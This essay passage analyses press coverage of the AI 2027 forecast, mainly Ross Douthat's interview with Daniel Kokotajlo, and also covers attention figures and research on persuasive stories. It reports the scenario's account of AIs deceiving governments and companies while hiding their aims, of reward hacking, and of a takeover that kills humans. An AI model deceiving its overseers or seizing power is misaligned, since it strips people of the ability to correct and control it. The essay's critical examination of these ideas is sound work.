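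Five pieces are a small and uneven sample. All are in English, four from American and British publications and one from a Substack magazine, and the scenario is a minor element in two of them. The sample excludes the longer treatments by Piper and Rothman and has nothing from the *Guardian*, the *Observer*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* or the *Washington Post*. The *Wall Street Journal* appears only through a quotation about something else. Because the sample consists of articles that name AI 2027, it also misses any columnists who thought the scenario too silly to mention. It can therefore show how interested writers handled the date, but not what share of the press took it seriously.

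## What did Ross Douthat ask its lead author, and what did he conclude?

Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Daniel Kokotajlo about AI 2027 for *Interesting Times*, his new podcast at the *New York Times*. The paper's Opinion section published the interview on 15 May, six weeks after the scenario appeared. Douthat is a conservative columnist who often writes about religion. Kokotajlo stated his case at length, whereas in a column such as Roose's the writer picks a few quotations and comments on them. Douthat's own view came out mostly in his questions. No outside critic took part, so Douthat, who has no technical background, had to raise every objection himself. But listeners heard both of the scenario's endings, which Roose had left out.

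According to the timestamps in The New York Times' episode listing for *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat and Kokotajlo reached AI's limitations after 38 and a half minutes and began the closing conversation at about 51. Before that, Douthat challenged one part of the forecast, the speed at which robots would arrive, and otherwise helped Kokotajlo explain it. He gave concrete examples, such as the falling price of designing and building an electric car. When Kokotajlo said that the AIs would kill all the humans, Douthat compared it to exterminating a colony of bunnies that made it harder to grow carrots. This made the argument easy to follow, but Douthat, the only sceptic present, went for long stretches without questioning it.

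Near the start, Kokotajlo said that the future is very hard to predict and that he now guessed "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat welcomed the extra year of human civilisation. Neither man mentioned that Kokotajlo's median had already been 2028 when AI 2027 came out, so it sounded as if he had just changed his mind. The *Times* still used 2027 in its headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Two weeks later, RealClearBooks' *What Will We Do With All That Free Time?* (2025) summarised the report as an outline of how AI could conquer humanity by 2027. People who saw only the headline or the summary would not have learned that Kokotajlo's guess was 2028.

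### Land, factories and red tape

Douthat had just watched a video of advanced robots struggling to open a refrigerator door, and he asked whether AI would speed up robotics too. Kokotajlo said it would, and predicted that plumbers and electricians would lose their jobs along with programmers. He expected superintelligent AIs to design the robots and to learn more from each experiment than human engineers could, making progress faster than the slow tinkering people expect from companies.

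Douthat accepted this for designing robots but doubted that it applied to building them. He had written about zoning, and he pointed out that a robot factory needs land and supply chains, which people control. He would bet on five to ten years between the invention of a good robot plumber and "tons and tons of factories" making them. He said this was one of the places where he was most sceptical, though he was doubting the timeline and not where the scenario ends up.

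Kokotajlo called that reasonable but guessed it would go substantially faster. In AI 2027 the government sets up special economic zones with no red tape. Kokotajlo asked Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligent advisers promise to transform the economy in one year if he helps them, or in ten if he leaves the regulations alone, while China races ahead. He said that after a year or so, a country that kept its AIs locked up would face a rival with better products, fleets of stealth drones and perhaps a way to shoot down nuclear missiles.

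This is a substantive answer to the question of permission. It also shows that the two men disagreed about little, since ten years under ordinary rules is the top of Douthat's own range. They disagreed over whether a frightened government would suspend the rules, and Kokotajlo gave a plausible reason why it might. His answer on supply chains was much weaker. A president can waive a planning law quickly, but people still have to mine the metal, make the motors and build the machines that make them. Kokotajlo said the government would help with raw materials and labour, but he didn't explain how much time that would save.

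Later in the conversation, Kokotajlo gave some evidence from outside the scenario. In the Second World War, the United States converted car factories to make bombers over a couple of years. He reasoned that superintelligence, being better than the best humans, could convert car factories to make robots in less than a year, maybe six months. The comparison avoids the problem of finding land, because the factories already exist. But Kokotajlo had said only that superintelligence would let people go "somewhat faster", and cutting two years to six months is a fourfold speed-up. He didn't derive that number, and Douthat didn't ask him to. Converting the first factories would also fall well short of the mass production Douthat was talking about.

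Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's other authors, has published an estimate closer to Douthat's. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he considers the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster. Alexander's question differs from Douthat's, since office work needs no robots and Alexander doesn't assume that governments clear the way. Still, if he thinks there is an even chance that offices will take ten years or more, Douthat's estimate of five to ten years for robot plumbers was not overly cautious.

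The dispute was still open at the end of 2026. In November, Patel (2026) hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He expected that in 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be a clear advance on the refrigerator video, but still far from being able to do a plumber's job.

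Douthat also expected delay because customers might not want the robots. A robot plumber might never be much better than a human one, and people might keep the human for ordinary human reasons. He admitted that the best AI models might already beat a human research assistant in some ways, but said he would hire a human anyway because he is stubborn. Kokotajlo replied that this was hard to predict and that everyone would find out in time, but otherwise he only restated the scenario, saying his group's guess was still roughly the speed shown in AI 2027.

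Kokotajlo's next reply was more interesting. He said the delay might not matter much. Even if the robot economy takes five years to build instead of one, the AIs could spend those years deceiving the White House and companies into thinking everything is going well. People would then have more time but no reason to use it. This moves the argument from timing to deception, where Kokotajlo was on firmer ground, because building factories more slowly doesn't make an AI honest.

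Kokotajlo probably understated the value of the extra time, though. In his own story, evidence against Agent-4 surfaces within weeks, and a committee of ten comes within a vote or two of acting on it. If investigators had, say, a 20% chance each year of exposing a hidden scheme, they would have a 67% chance over five years. Kokotajlo could answer that the yearly chance would fall as the AIs got better at hiding, as it does in AI 2027. But then he would have to defend that assumption, because the observation that governments can be fooled would no longer be enough to support his reply.

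### Hallucinations, and waiting for a disaster

Douthat began what he called "pressure testing" by asking about hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. The *Times* had recently reported that some of the newest models were better at mathematics or physics but hallucinated more. He wondered whether AI was running into trade-offs that would limit how far it could go.

Kokotajlo first distinguished lies from mistakes. He said that most hallucinations, perhaps the vast majority, are just mistakes, and he used the word "lie" only where there was evidence that the model knew a statement was false. Responding to the interview in *Life beyond screens*, the religion writer Terry Mattingly (2025) started from the commandment against bearing false witness and asked whether a computer can lie, and then whether it can sin. Kokotajlo's use of "lie" requires only that the model has the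 correct information and gives out something else, so it doesn't depend on whether a computer can sin.

The distinction is useful, but Douthat had asked whether the mistakes would put a ceiling on what AI can do. Kokotajlo granted that the path to superintelligence would not be "a smooth, straight line", a concession one would not expect from him after reading AI 2027 or its critics. He then turned to an obstacle that interested him more, reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. He was glad that it was already happening, because companies had a couple of years to work on it, and he wanted to see whether they would fix the problem or hide it. His answer explains clearly why AI might be dangerous, but it does not address Douthat's question about a ceiling.

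Douthat then turned to politics, saying that in his experience governments are very bad at regulating against problems they haven't yet suffered from in some big way. He suggested that people who want limits on AI should perhaps root for an accident in which an AI running an important safety system makes a mistake, people die, and horrified voters demand regulation. He admitted that this sounded sinister. Kokotajlo wouldn't hope for deaths, but he agreed that people learn best from harsh experience. He was frightened that with an AI takeover, the experience would come too late. Chatbots caught lying gave scientists a small early example to study, but nobody dies when a chatbot invents a link, so such cases wouldn't lead a government to regulate.

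This exchange makes AI 2027's forecast darker, so it is odd to count it as an objection. If Douthat is right about governments, the hopeful ending becomes less likely, because it depends on officials and executives voting to slow down on incomplete evidence before anyone has been hurt. Douthat had earlier expected slow politics to hold up the robot factories, but here it lets AI companies carry on without new rules. Both could easily happen together, with planning boards delaying construction for years while nobody regulates what goes on in the data centres.

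### Does a takeover need a conscious AI?

Douthat had noticed that AI researchers often say it doesn't matter whether an AI is conscious, then talk as if it were conscious. He thought it might matter a good deal. He used "consciousness" to mean the ability to stand outside one's own thinking. An AI with that ability might catch its own hallucinations. It might also form an independent view of its "cosmic destiny", which could make it more likely to wipe people out than an AI that was just doing research.

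Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, separated what an AI does from what, if anything, it feels. Superintelligent AI would pursue goals, make plans and react to events, so it would pass the behavioural tests that people apply to dogs or fish. He called it controversial whether it would also have real experience, though he thought most philosophers would say it probably would. On Douthat's definition, however, consciousness affects behaviour. Companies will train AIs to be very good at difficult tasks, and nobody can be very good at them without reflecting on how they might be wrong. So if consciousness is reflection, the training will produce it.

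Kokotajlo's best answer of the interview was that if consciousness changes what an AI can do, developers who train for ability have a reason to produce it, and if it changes nothing, a takeover doesn't need it. The argument's one gap, which Douthat spotted, is that it assumes training can produce the useful kind of consciousness at all. Kokotajlo replied that these systems "are trained; they're not built", so developers don't have to understand how they work. That is true, and it means a lack of understanding needn't stop developers, but it doesn't show that training can produce every ability they want.

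Kokotajlo's account of motives also makes Douthat's worry about cosmic destiny unnecessary. He compared an AI to a call-centre worker who seems to want only to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever determines his pay. The worker got this second aim from his employer's incentives and learned not to mention it, without forming any view of his place in the universe. Agent-4 gets its aims in much the same way in AI 2027.

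### How much can intelligence do?

Douthat saw an assumption behind all these questions that a sufficiently capable intelligence can do anything. He said that an AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola is impressive, but that this doesn't give it control of a democracy. Kokotajlo completely agreed. He said that one has to consider each ability separately and ask how much real power it would bring, and that his group had done so when writing the scenario, giving the wartime factories as an example.

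The method is right, but the example concerns manufacturing, and Douthat had asked about persuasion. Kokotajlo could have pointed to Agent-5's ordinary lobbying in the race ending, but the published conversation doesn't include this. He also didn't apply the method consistently. Earlier he had said it was "sticking your head in the sand" to think that superintelligent AIs with a year, plenty of money and no red tape couldn't find a way to undermine nuclear deterrence. He suggested laser arrays "or whatever it is". Douthat later questioned this assumption, but at the time he let it pass and called the resulting fear of a first strike reasonable.

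Douthat and Kokotajlo also discussed who would hold power if the AIs did obey. Douthat thought that even the hopeful ending was incompatible with representative democracy, because a few experts would form something like a priestly caste between the machines and everyone else. Kokotajlo said it was a bit worse than that, with one to three "armies" of superintelligent AIs, each controlled by its owner, by default a chief executive. He described an "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse that afflicts some oil states. He said that even a dictator today has to treat people tolerably, because his wealth and power depend on them. In perhaps ten years, wealth and military force would come from AIs and robots, so rulers would no longer have to treat people tolerably to keep power.

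Kokotajlo thought institutions could prevent this. The United States has a powerful army, but checks on its commander keep him from controlling the country, and Congress or the public could oversee AIs in a similar way. His own previous point weakens this analogy. Civilian control of an army works partly because soldiers can refuse orders and taxpayers can withhold money. A ruler whose soldiers and workers are all machines doesn't depend on human soldiers or taxpayers, so lawmakers would have to put new checks in place while people still had some leverage.

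### Star Trek and the machine god

Douthat ended by asking what purpose people would have if AI did all the work and nobody died, and how Kokotajlo would bring up his own children. Kokotajlo said he had thought about this much less than the rest. He said children would no longer need to prepare for an economy, and adult life might be a series of things done for fun, rather like video games. He would try to teach his children wisdom and virtue because they are good in themselves. Then he asked Douthat what the purpose of humanity is now.

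Douthat said he had a religious answer but would save it for another conversation. Instead he offered *Star Trek*, despite disagreeing with its politics. In its world, scarcity has been conquered and the ship has a computer, but people still command it and go exploring. Kokotajlo liked the idea of expanding into space, and of ending poverty, disease and war first. But he said the AIs would do it, and people who tried to help with the planning "would only be messing things up". At most, he said, the AIs would be acting on human instructions.

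They disagreed more sharply about this than about dates, and no forecast could settle it. Douthat wanted people to keep some control over the technology. In the future Kokotajlo considered a success, people keep the right to give instructions but have no part in carrying them out. Douthat ended the interview by promising to see him on the front lines of the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Kokotajlo said, "Hopefully not. I hope I'm very wrong."

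Religious language runs through the episode. Douthat introduced Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse" and spoke of a "machine god" that might bring a strange utopia or kill everyone. Scholars call part of this pattern "millenarianism," which an essay on the Social Science Research Council's MediaWell site uses to mean belief in a utopian age that arrives through upheaval and destruction. AI 2027 fits the idea poorly, because the race ending brings destruction with no better world for people afterwards, and the slowdown ending brings abundance without the catastrophe. Douthat's religious language also makes Kokotajlo sound as certain as a prophet, although he spent much of the hour saying that things could go faster or slower and that he might be wrong. Douthat takes prophecy seriously, so he probably didn't mean it as mockery, but it still encouraged listeners to ask whether they believed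 Kokotajlo instead of which steps in his forecast were weak.

The investor Peter Thiel, a later guest, used the same language to criticize people who give such warnings. He told Douthat that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk, according to The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a critical article about the interview. *se gyges response to ai 2027* quotes Vice President JD Vance, another guest, telling Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

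### Three reasons to take it seriously

In a newsletter the next day, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, Douthat (2025) said that he was not taking his family to "an Alaskan bunker" and that Kokotajlo conceded reality would probably differ from the scenario. He then offered three reasons for taking the forecast seriously anyway.

He first argued that AI had repeatedly improved faster than many observers expected, so aggressive predictions, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had been better guides than cautious ones. That is mostly true of what AI systems can do, but not of what happens outside the laboratory, as Kokotajlo's predictions about chip factories and Hinton's about radiologists showed. Douthat's doubts about land and plumbers were about this kind of practical change, so his argument supports the scenario's predictions about data centres better than those about robot zones.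 Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is also only one example, and people noticed it because it had turned out well.

Both camps have cited later events. Alexander, an interested party, credits AI 2027 with predicting the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026 in his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing Plan A*. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took a later forecast date from Kokotajlo as proof that the problems should have been clear from the start. They are discussing different predictions, and a forecaster can be right about programmers' tools in 2026 but wrong about superintelligence in 2027. Douthat asked readers only to be open to "high strangeness" and sudden rupture.

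His second reason was that slower progress would still bring milder versions of the scenario's two great problems, human obsolescence and a disaster caused by AI running amok. This reason has the advantage of not depending on the date. In the interview he had also separated the timeline from the larger question, which he thought worth testing whether the takeover came in 2027 or 2037. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo reached a similar position in 2026, agreeing that society needs a plan given either man's odds.

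But a milder version may be a different problem. Kokotajlo told Douthat that automation used to free workers for new jobs, and that this time AI could do the new jobs as well. That is true only if AI can do nearly everything. A weaker AI would leave some work for people to move into, and governments have at least some experience with that kind of change. Disasters differ too, since testing and backup systems are the response to an AI that makes a fatal error but wouldn't stop one that hides its aims from its testers. Douthat's second reason is a good reason to worry about AI, but someone could fully accept it and still think AI 2027 is mistaken about nearly everything.

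Finally, Douthat pointed out that many of the rich and powerful people building AI share these radical visions. Even if they are deluded, he wrote, it is notable that leading capitalists believe they are "conjuring gods or demons". Kokotajlo had given him some evidence for this, citing emails from court cases in which OpenAI's founders argued over who would control the company. They said they had started it to prevent an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Douthat also brought up a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about humans merging with machines. Kokotajlo said that few people in AI held that idea, and that the common expectation was that superintelligent AI would run everything while people sipped margaritas.

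The executives' agreement with Kokotajlo is a reason to pay attention to the forecast, because what they believe affects what they build and how much they spend on it, whether or not it works. But it isn't a reason to believe the forecast. As evidence about the date, it is as weak as the corporate planning that Roose cited, since the same companies were raising money. It also isn't independent evidence, because Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and formed his views in the same small community as the executives.

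### His columns in 2026

Nine months later, Douthat made the point about incentives himself in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (Douthat, 2026), a column that doesn't name AI 2027. He compared people outside the AI industry to Europeans in about 1500, who had to judge the Americas from the dispatches of adventurers with "every incentive to hype the golden possibilities". He said he was in the same position, as a non-coder who lives far from the Bay Area, and that everyone he talked to told him something different.

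Douthat sorted people's expectations of AI into three groups. Some expected it to matter about as much as the internet, like travellers who thought Columbus had found some interesting islands. Others expected another Industrial Revolution, which he compared to finding whole continents. The last group expected utopia or extinction, and he likened them to Ponce de León looking for the Fountain of Youth. The middle group was right about the Americas, but Douthat warned that nobody could have been sure of that in 1500 and that the middle group need not be right about AI. He also noted that expectations had cooled at times in 2025, then revived with new coding agents from Anthropic. To show how strange things were getting, he pointed readers to Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another about consciousness, religion and how to hide things from humans.

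The essayist Freddie deBoer replied in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* that the media had talked about little except AI for more than three years, and that a real transformation wouldn't need columnists to plead for attention. He was right about Moltbook. The posts are poor evidence of a plan, because language models that write about concealment when other models prompt them are doing what they have always done. His larger argument works less well against a scenario like Kokotajlo's, in which the decisive events happen out of public sight and the AI's power becomes obvious only when it is too late to argue about regulation.

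In *How Fast Can A.I. Change the Workplace?* (14 February), Douthat (2026) returned to the objection he had put to Kokotajlo. He now thought it impossible to look at current models and deny that they could eventually replace a lot of human jobs, but he still doubted whether people inside the "hype loop" were right about how fast this would happen.

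## Why did a dated story draw so much attention?

AI 2027 already had a large audience when Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and that 166,000 watched the launch interview Kokotajlo and Alexander gave to Dwarkesh Patel. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, put the early traffic at "something like a million", probably repeating the team's own count. At the end of the year, the people who built the website claimed about 5 million users in an appeal for donations. All of these sources had reasons to want a large figure, and a count of visitors doesn't show how many finished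 the very long document.

YouTube brought the story to still more people. 80,000 Hours (2025) had expected its video about the scenario, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) put the count above 10 million by March 2026. The average view covered 29% of the video, so no more than 58% of views can have reached the halfway point (0.29 ÷ 0.5). Both endings come in the second half, so a great many viewers must have watched the story grow steadily more alarming without reaching either one.

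### How the story reached journalists

Roose visited the authors before the scenario was public, so its popularity can't explain his column. His early access was part of a larger effort. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, journalists had taken part in its war games, four-hour sessions that start in the story's April 2027. Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication. The acknowledgements include Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, so a reporter seeking an expert that week had a fair chance of finding one who already knew the document. Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer, worked on communications. These efforts made coverage easier to get but didn't guarantee that it would be friendly, as Marcus's criticism showed.

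Roose also had a reason to accept the invitation. He had interviewed Kokotajlo the year before, and he mentions in his column in The Star that Kokotajlo wrote detailed internal reports at OpenAI on how the race to AGI might unfold. Readers could take the scenario as a kind of leak about what people inside the companies expected. Kokotajlo encouraged this reading when he told 80,000 Hours that the story would seem less wild to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind because many of them expected something like it.

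His 2021 post gave journalists a second credential to cite. Inference Magazine's review called that forecast "shockingly accurate" and mentioned his whistleblowing before discussing the new forecast, and the narrator of the 80,000 Hours video introduces him as "very early and very right" about AI. Such a record is useful to writers who can't evaluate a model of AI progress, because they can still check whether someone's earlier predictions came true. But it is a much weaker guide to whether he will be right again, particularly about events unlike any he had forecast.

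### The date, the scenes and the charts

Zuckerman thought the boldness of the claim had drawn the attention, writing in Prospect that Kokotajlo "leapt into the limelight" with it. The date was also much easier to use in a headline, as The Week and the *Times* both found, than the authors' differing median estimates. Alexander subtitled his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which is more accurate than the title, but few editors would have put it on a cover.

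The scenario also has scenes that are easy to retell. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who interviewed two of the scenario's authors for a podcast on law and national security, introduced the theft of Agent-2 as a "great plot twist" and apologised for asking for spoilers. The plot gave him a way to start discussing how the forecast worked, which takes up much of *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). A columnist can likewise describe the spies or the committee vote in a couple of sentences, whereas a probability distribution takes several paragraphs to explain and is harder to remember.

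It is difficult to say how much of this was Alexander's doing. The website credits him with the fun parts of the text and everyone else with the boring parts, but the other four wrote the plot, including the spies, the vote and the whistleblower. Alexander also hoped his celebrity would make people listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor who appears beside an aid expert to discuss a famine. That probably worked on the many people in technology who read his blog. It probably mattered little to Roose's general readers, since Roose mentioned him in one sentence, as the writer the group brought in.

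The website has a panel of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls. When Kokotajlo and Lifland posted the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, they urged people to read it on the website instead because of this panel. For the end of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues show OpenBrain with annual revenue of $35 billion and AI using 2.5% of American power capacity. Such exact numbers about an imaginary company make the page look like an analyst's report. Frazier also praised the graphics, though he said he had listened to part of the text while running and so can't have seen them for that part. People who watched a video or read a column didn't see the panel either, so it probably did more for the document's credibility than for its reach.

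80,000 Hours tried to work out why its own video had done so well. It listed a story that kept people watching, a charming presenter, expensive-looking photography, a newsletter to 500,000 people, and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails, which it called crucial. It also thought that AI 2027 "seems to do well by default", since a BBC World Service video on the scenario had done unusually well and another YouTuber's video had drawn 8.1 times her average audience. These videos were picked out after they had succeeded, and nobody has counted the AI 2027 videos that failed.

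The team's next video, about Grok, the xAI chatbot that had called itself "MechaHitler", is a better comparison because it had the same presenter, a similar budget and a story of its own. By December it had 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the AI 2027 video. Viewers watched a larger share of it, 35%, so the storytelling seems to have held people at least as well. Some of the difference in views is because the AI 2027 video had been out three months longer and had the novelty of being a channel's first. The AI 2027 video also got more of its traffic from outside YouTube, 4% compared with 1.1%. 80,000 Hours noticed people sharing it in group chats, as people tend to do with a forecast of human extinction within five years, whatever they think of it.

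### Other widely read texts about AI

Some earlier and later texts had only some of these advantages. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish places AI 2027 in a line that runs from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* through Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner published his report in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him, and he too launched it with a long interview on Patel's podcast. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a phrase the AI 2027 team later used too. But he made his case with trend lines and essays, without characters or a plot, and told readers that they only needed to believe in straight lines on a graph. Policymakers nevertheless read the report widely.

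Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is even less like a story. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and spent most of the essay on what it could do for medicine, poverty and government. He avoided the trappings of science fiction because he thought they made people take the subject less seriously. He didn't need them to get attention, since journalists will read 14,000 words by the head of a leading AI company because of what he might do next. A small nonprofit in Berkeley doesn't have that advantage.

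Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which James van Geelen and Alap Shah wrote in February 2026, is closer to AI 2027 in form. It is a dated narrative in which AI agents replace well-paid office workers, output keeps growing, and spending collapses because those workers can no longer buy things. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak, and the trouble spreads to mortgages and private lending. Van Geelen and Shah called it a scenario and a thought exercise, and said it was not a prediction. It had millions of views within days, and journalists blamed it for a fall in the shares of large technology and financial companies.

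If those reports were right, this is the most tangible effect any of these texts has had, but it is poor evidence that readers believed the story. An investor who had not considered a scenario before and now gives it a 2% chance has a reason to sell a little. So does one who thinks it is nonsense but expects others to sell. Share prices also move for many reasons at once. The *Financial Times* and *The Economist* both attacked the economics while the story was still spreading.

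The Princeton paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which had no plot or predicted date, came out in the same month as AI 2027. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that both documents reached far more readers than their authors expected.

| Text | Near date | Told as a story | Who wrote it | Reported attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
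| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | AGI by 2027 | No | Former OpenAI researcher | Widely read by policymakers |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Possibly 2026 | No | Chief executive of Anthropic | Roose names it as a leading manifesto |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Yes | Group led by a former OpenAI researcher | Almost a million visitors in a few weeks |
| *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | None | No | Princeton computer scientists | More readers than its authors expected |
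| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, 2026 | 2028 | Yes | Writers for investors | Millions of views; reported falls in share prices |

No single feature was necessary, and a dated story wasn't sufficient. Alexander named two writers, L Rudolf L and Josh C, who had already published concrete scenarios, and the AI Futures Project lists *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *A History of The Future* as examples of the kind of rival scenario it wanted. The first has a nearer deadline in its title than AI 2027 had. Neither became a regular subject for newspaper columnists. Alexander thought AI 2027 was more detailed and better supported, which may be part of the reason. AI 2027 also had a lead author whom the *Times* had already written about, and a team that had spent months showing drafts to people.

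### Does a vivid story make people believe it?

Readers can pay attention to a story without believing it, but psychologists have found several ways in which detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. The best known is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler claim it contains. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, so "AI surpasses human researchers in 2027" is at least as probable as "China steals an American model in February 2027, and AI surpasses human researchers that year". Many readers will find the second more convincing because it includes a reason for everyone to hurry.

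In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Marcus later used this experiment against AI 2027.

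Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the case of AI 2027. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% when the invasion was included as a cause. Each analyst saw only one version, as most readers of AI 2027 see only the story, and experience in forecasting didn't prevent the error.

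Critics have argued that the Linda problem exaggerates the error, because people don't always use "probable" in the mathematical sense. When Klaus Fiedler (1988) asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, the error rate fell from 91% to 22%. But in a later replication of work on this dispute, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) found that neither frequencies nor clearer wording removed the error when it occurred. The Istanbul result is harder to attribute to wording, since the analysts gave numerical estimates. However, an effect on events that people consider almost impossible may not carry over to ones they think have a 10% or 20% chance.

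Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group was more inclined to expect the result it had imagined. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) told some householders in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who were only told about them. But imagining cable may have made people want it more without making subscribing seem more likely.

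Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who hadn't tried to imagine it. Those who read about vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, found it hard to imagine and thought they were less likely to catch it. An AI takeover described in the abstract is also hard to picture, and people who try and fail may dismiss it for that reason alone. The leaked memo and committee vote in AI 2027 are easy to picture. The story could therefore be correcting a bias against the unfamiliar as well as creating one in its own favour, and the experiments can't show which effect is larger.

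Melanie Green and Timothy Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000) examined how absorption in a story was related to readers' beliefs. Participants read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Those who became more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied, for instance about how much freedom such patients should have, and noticed fewer false notes in the text. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. If that holds for AI 2027, the caveat that it was one possible future and the columnists' remarks about science fiction may have had less effect on readers than its writers or the columnists assumed. However, Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than varying it, so people who already agreed with the story may have found it more absorbing. When Kurt Braddock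 and James Dillard (2016) pooled later experiments, they found that stories do shift beliefs, but the effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variation in what people believed.

None of these psychologists tested AI 2027. 80,000 Hours, with millions of viewers, was well placed to try, but wrote that it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did. A simple test would be to give some people the story, others the research supplements and the rest nothing, then ask everyone how likely a superhuman coder is by a given date. Higher estimates among the story's readers wouldn't prove that they had been fooled. Many people had never considered that AI might automate AI research, and learning of a plausible mechanism is a good reason to raise an estimate.

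### The authors' case for detail

Kokotajlo and Lifland think detail makes forecasts better. On the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Lifland said that a specific account lets a critic point to the step that seems wrong. To support his argument about consistency, Kokotajlo cited workshops where he and Lifland gave people a couple of hours to write out how they thought the next few decades of AI would go. Several found that their expectations didn't fit together. They had listed impressive advances for the next few years, then left a gap of perhaps 15 years before superintelligence, which they couldn't justify when they looked at it. They concluded that superintelligence would come sooner than they had thought.

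That is what we would expect if writing a scenario exposes mistakes, but also, given Carroll's experiment, if two hours of imagining superintelligence simply makes it feel closer. The direction of the changes might help separate these explanations, because an exercise that only exposed mistakes should move some people's dates later. Kokotajlo mentioned only people whose dates got earlier, but he was giving an example in conversation, and the workshops may well have moved other people's dates later.

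A detailed story can also make slower AI progress easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a good rival scenario, and a writer called Yitzi soon produced one in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. Someone who reads both stories will have imagined delay as concretely as disaster, but most readers won't have done so because columnists retold only AI 2027.

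The authors also argue that a specific forecast can be checked. They invited sceptics to bet and confirmed two bets in the first weeks. Diego Basch staked $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Although the scenario contains hundreds of details, Kokotajlo and colleagues found that most of the offers came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and they were reluctant to keep betting on the same question.

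The second bet covers the forecast as a whole. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 AI 2027 will have proved less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. He stands to win $100 or lose $800, so the bet favours him only if AI 2027 has less than a one in nine chance of matching the older forecast. The team member who announced the bet disagreed with Kokotajlo about the odds and wrote that they were "basically giving money away to Jan".

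## Was it science fiction presented as forecasting?

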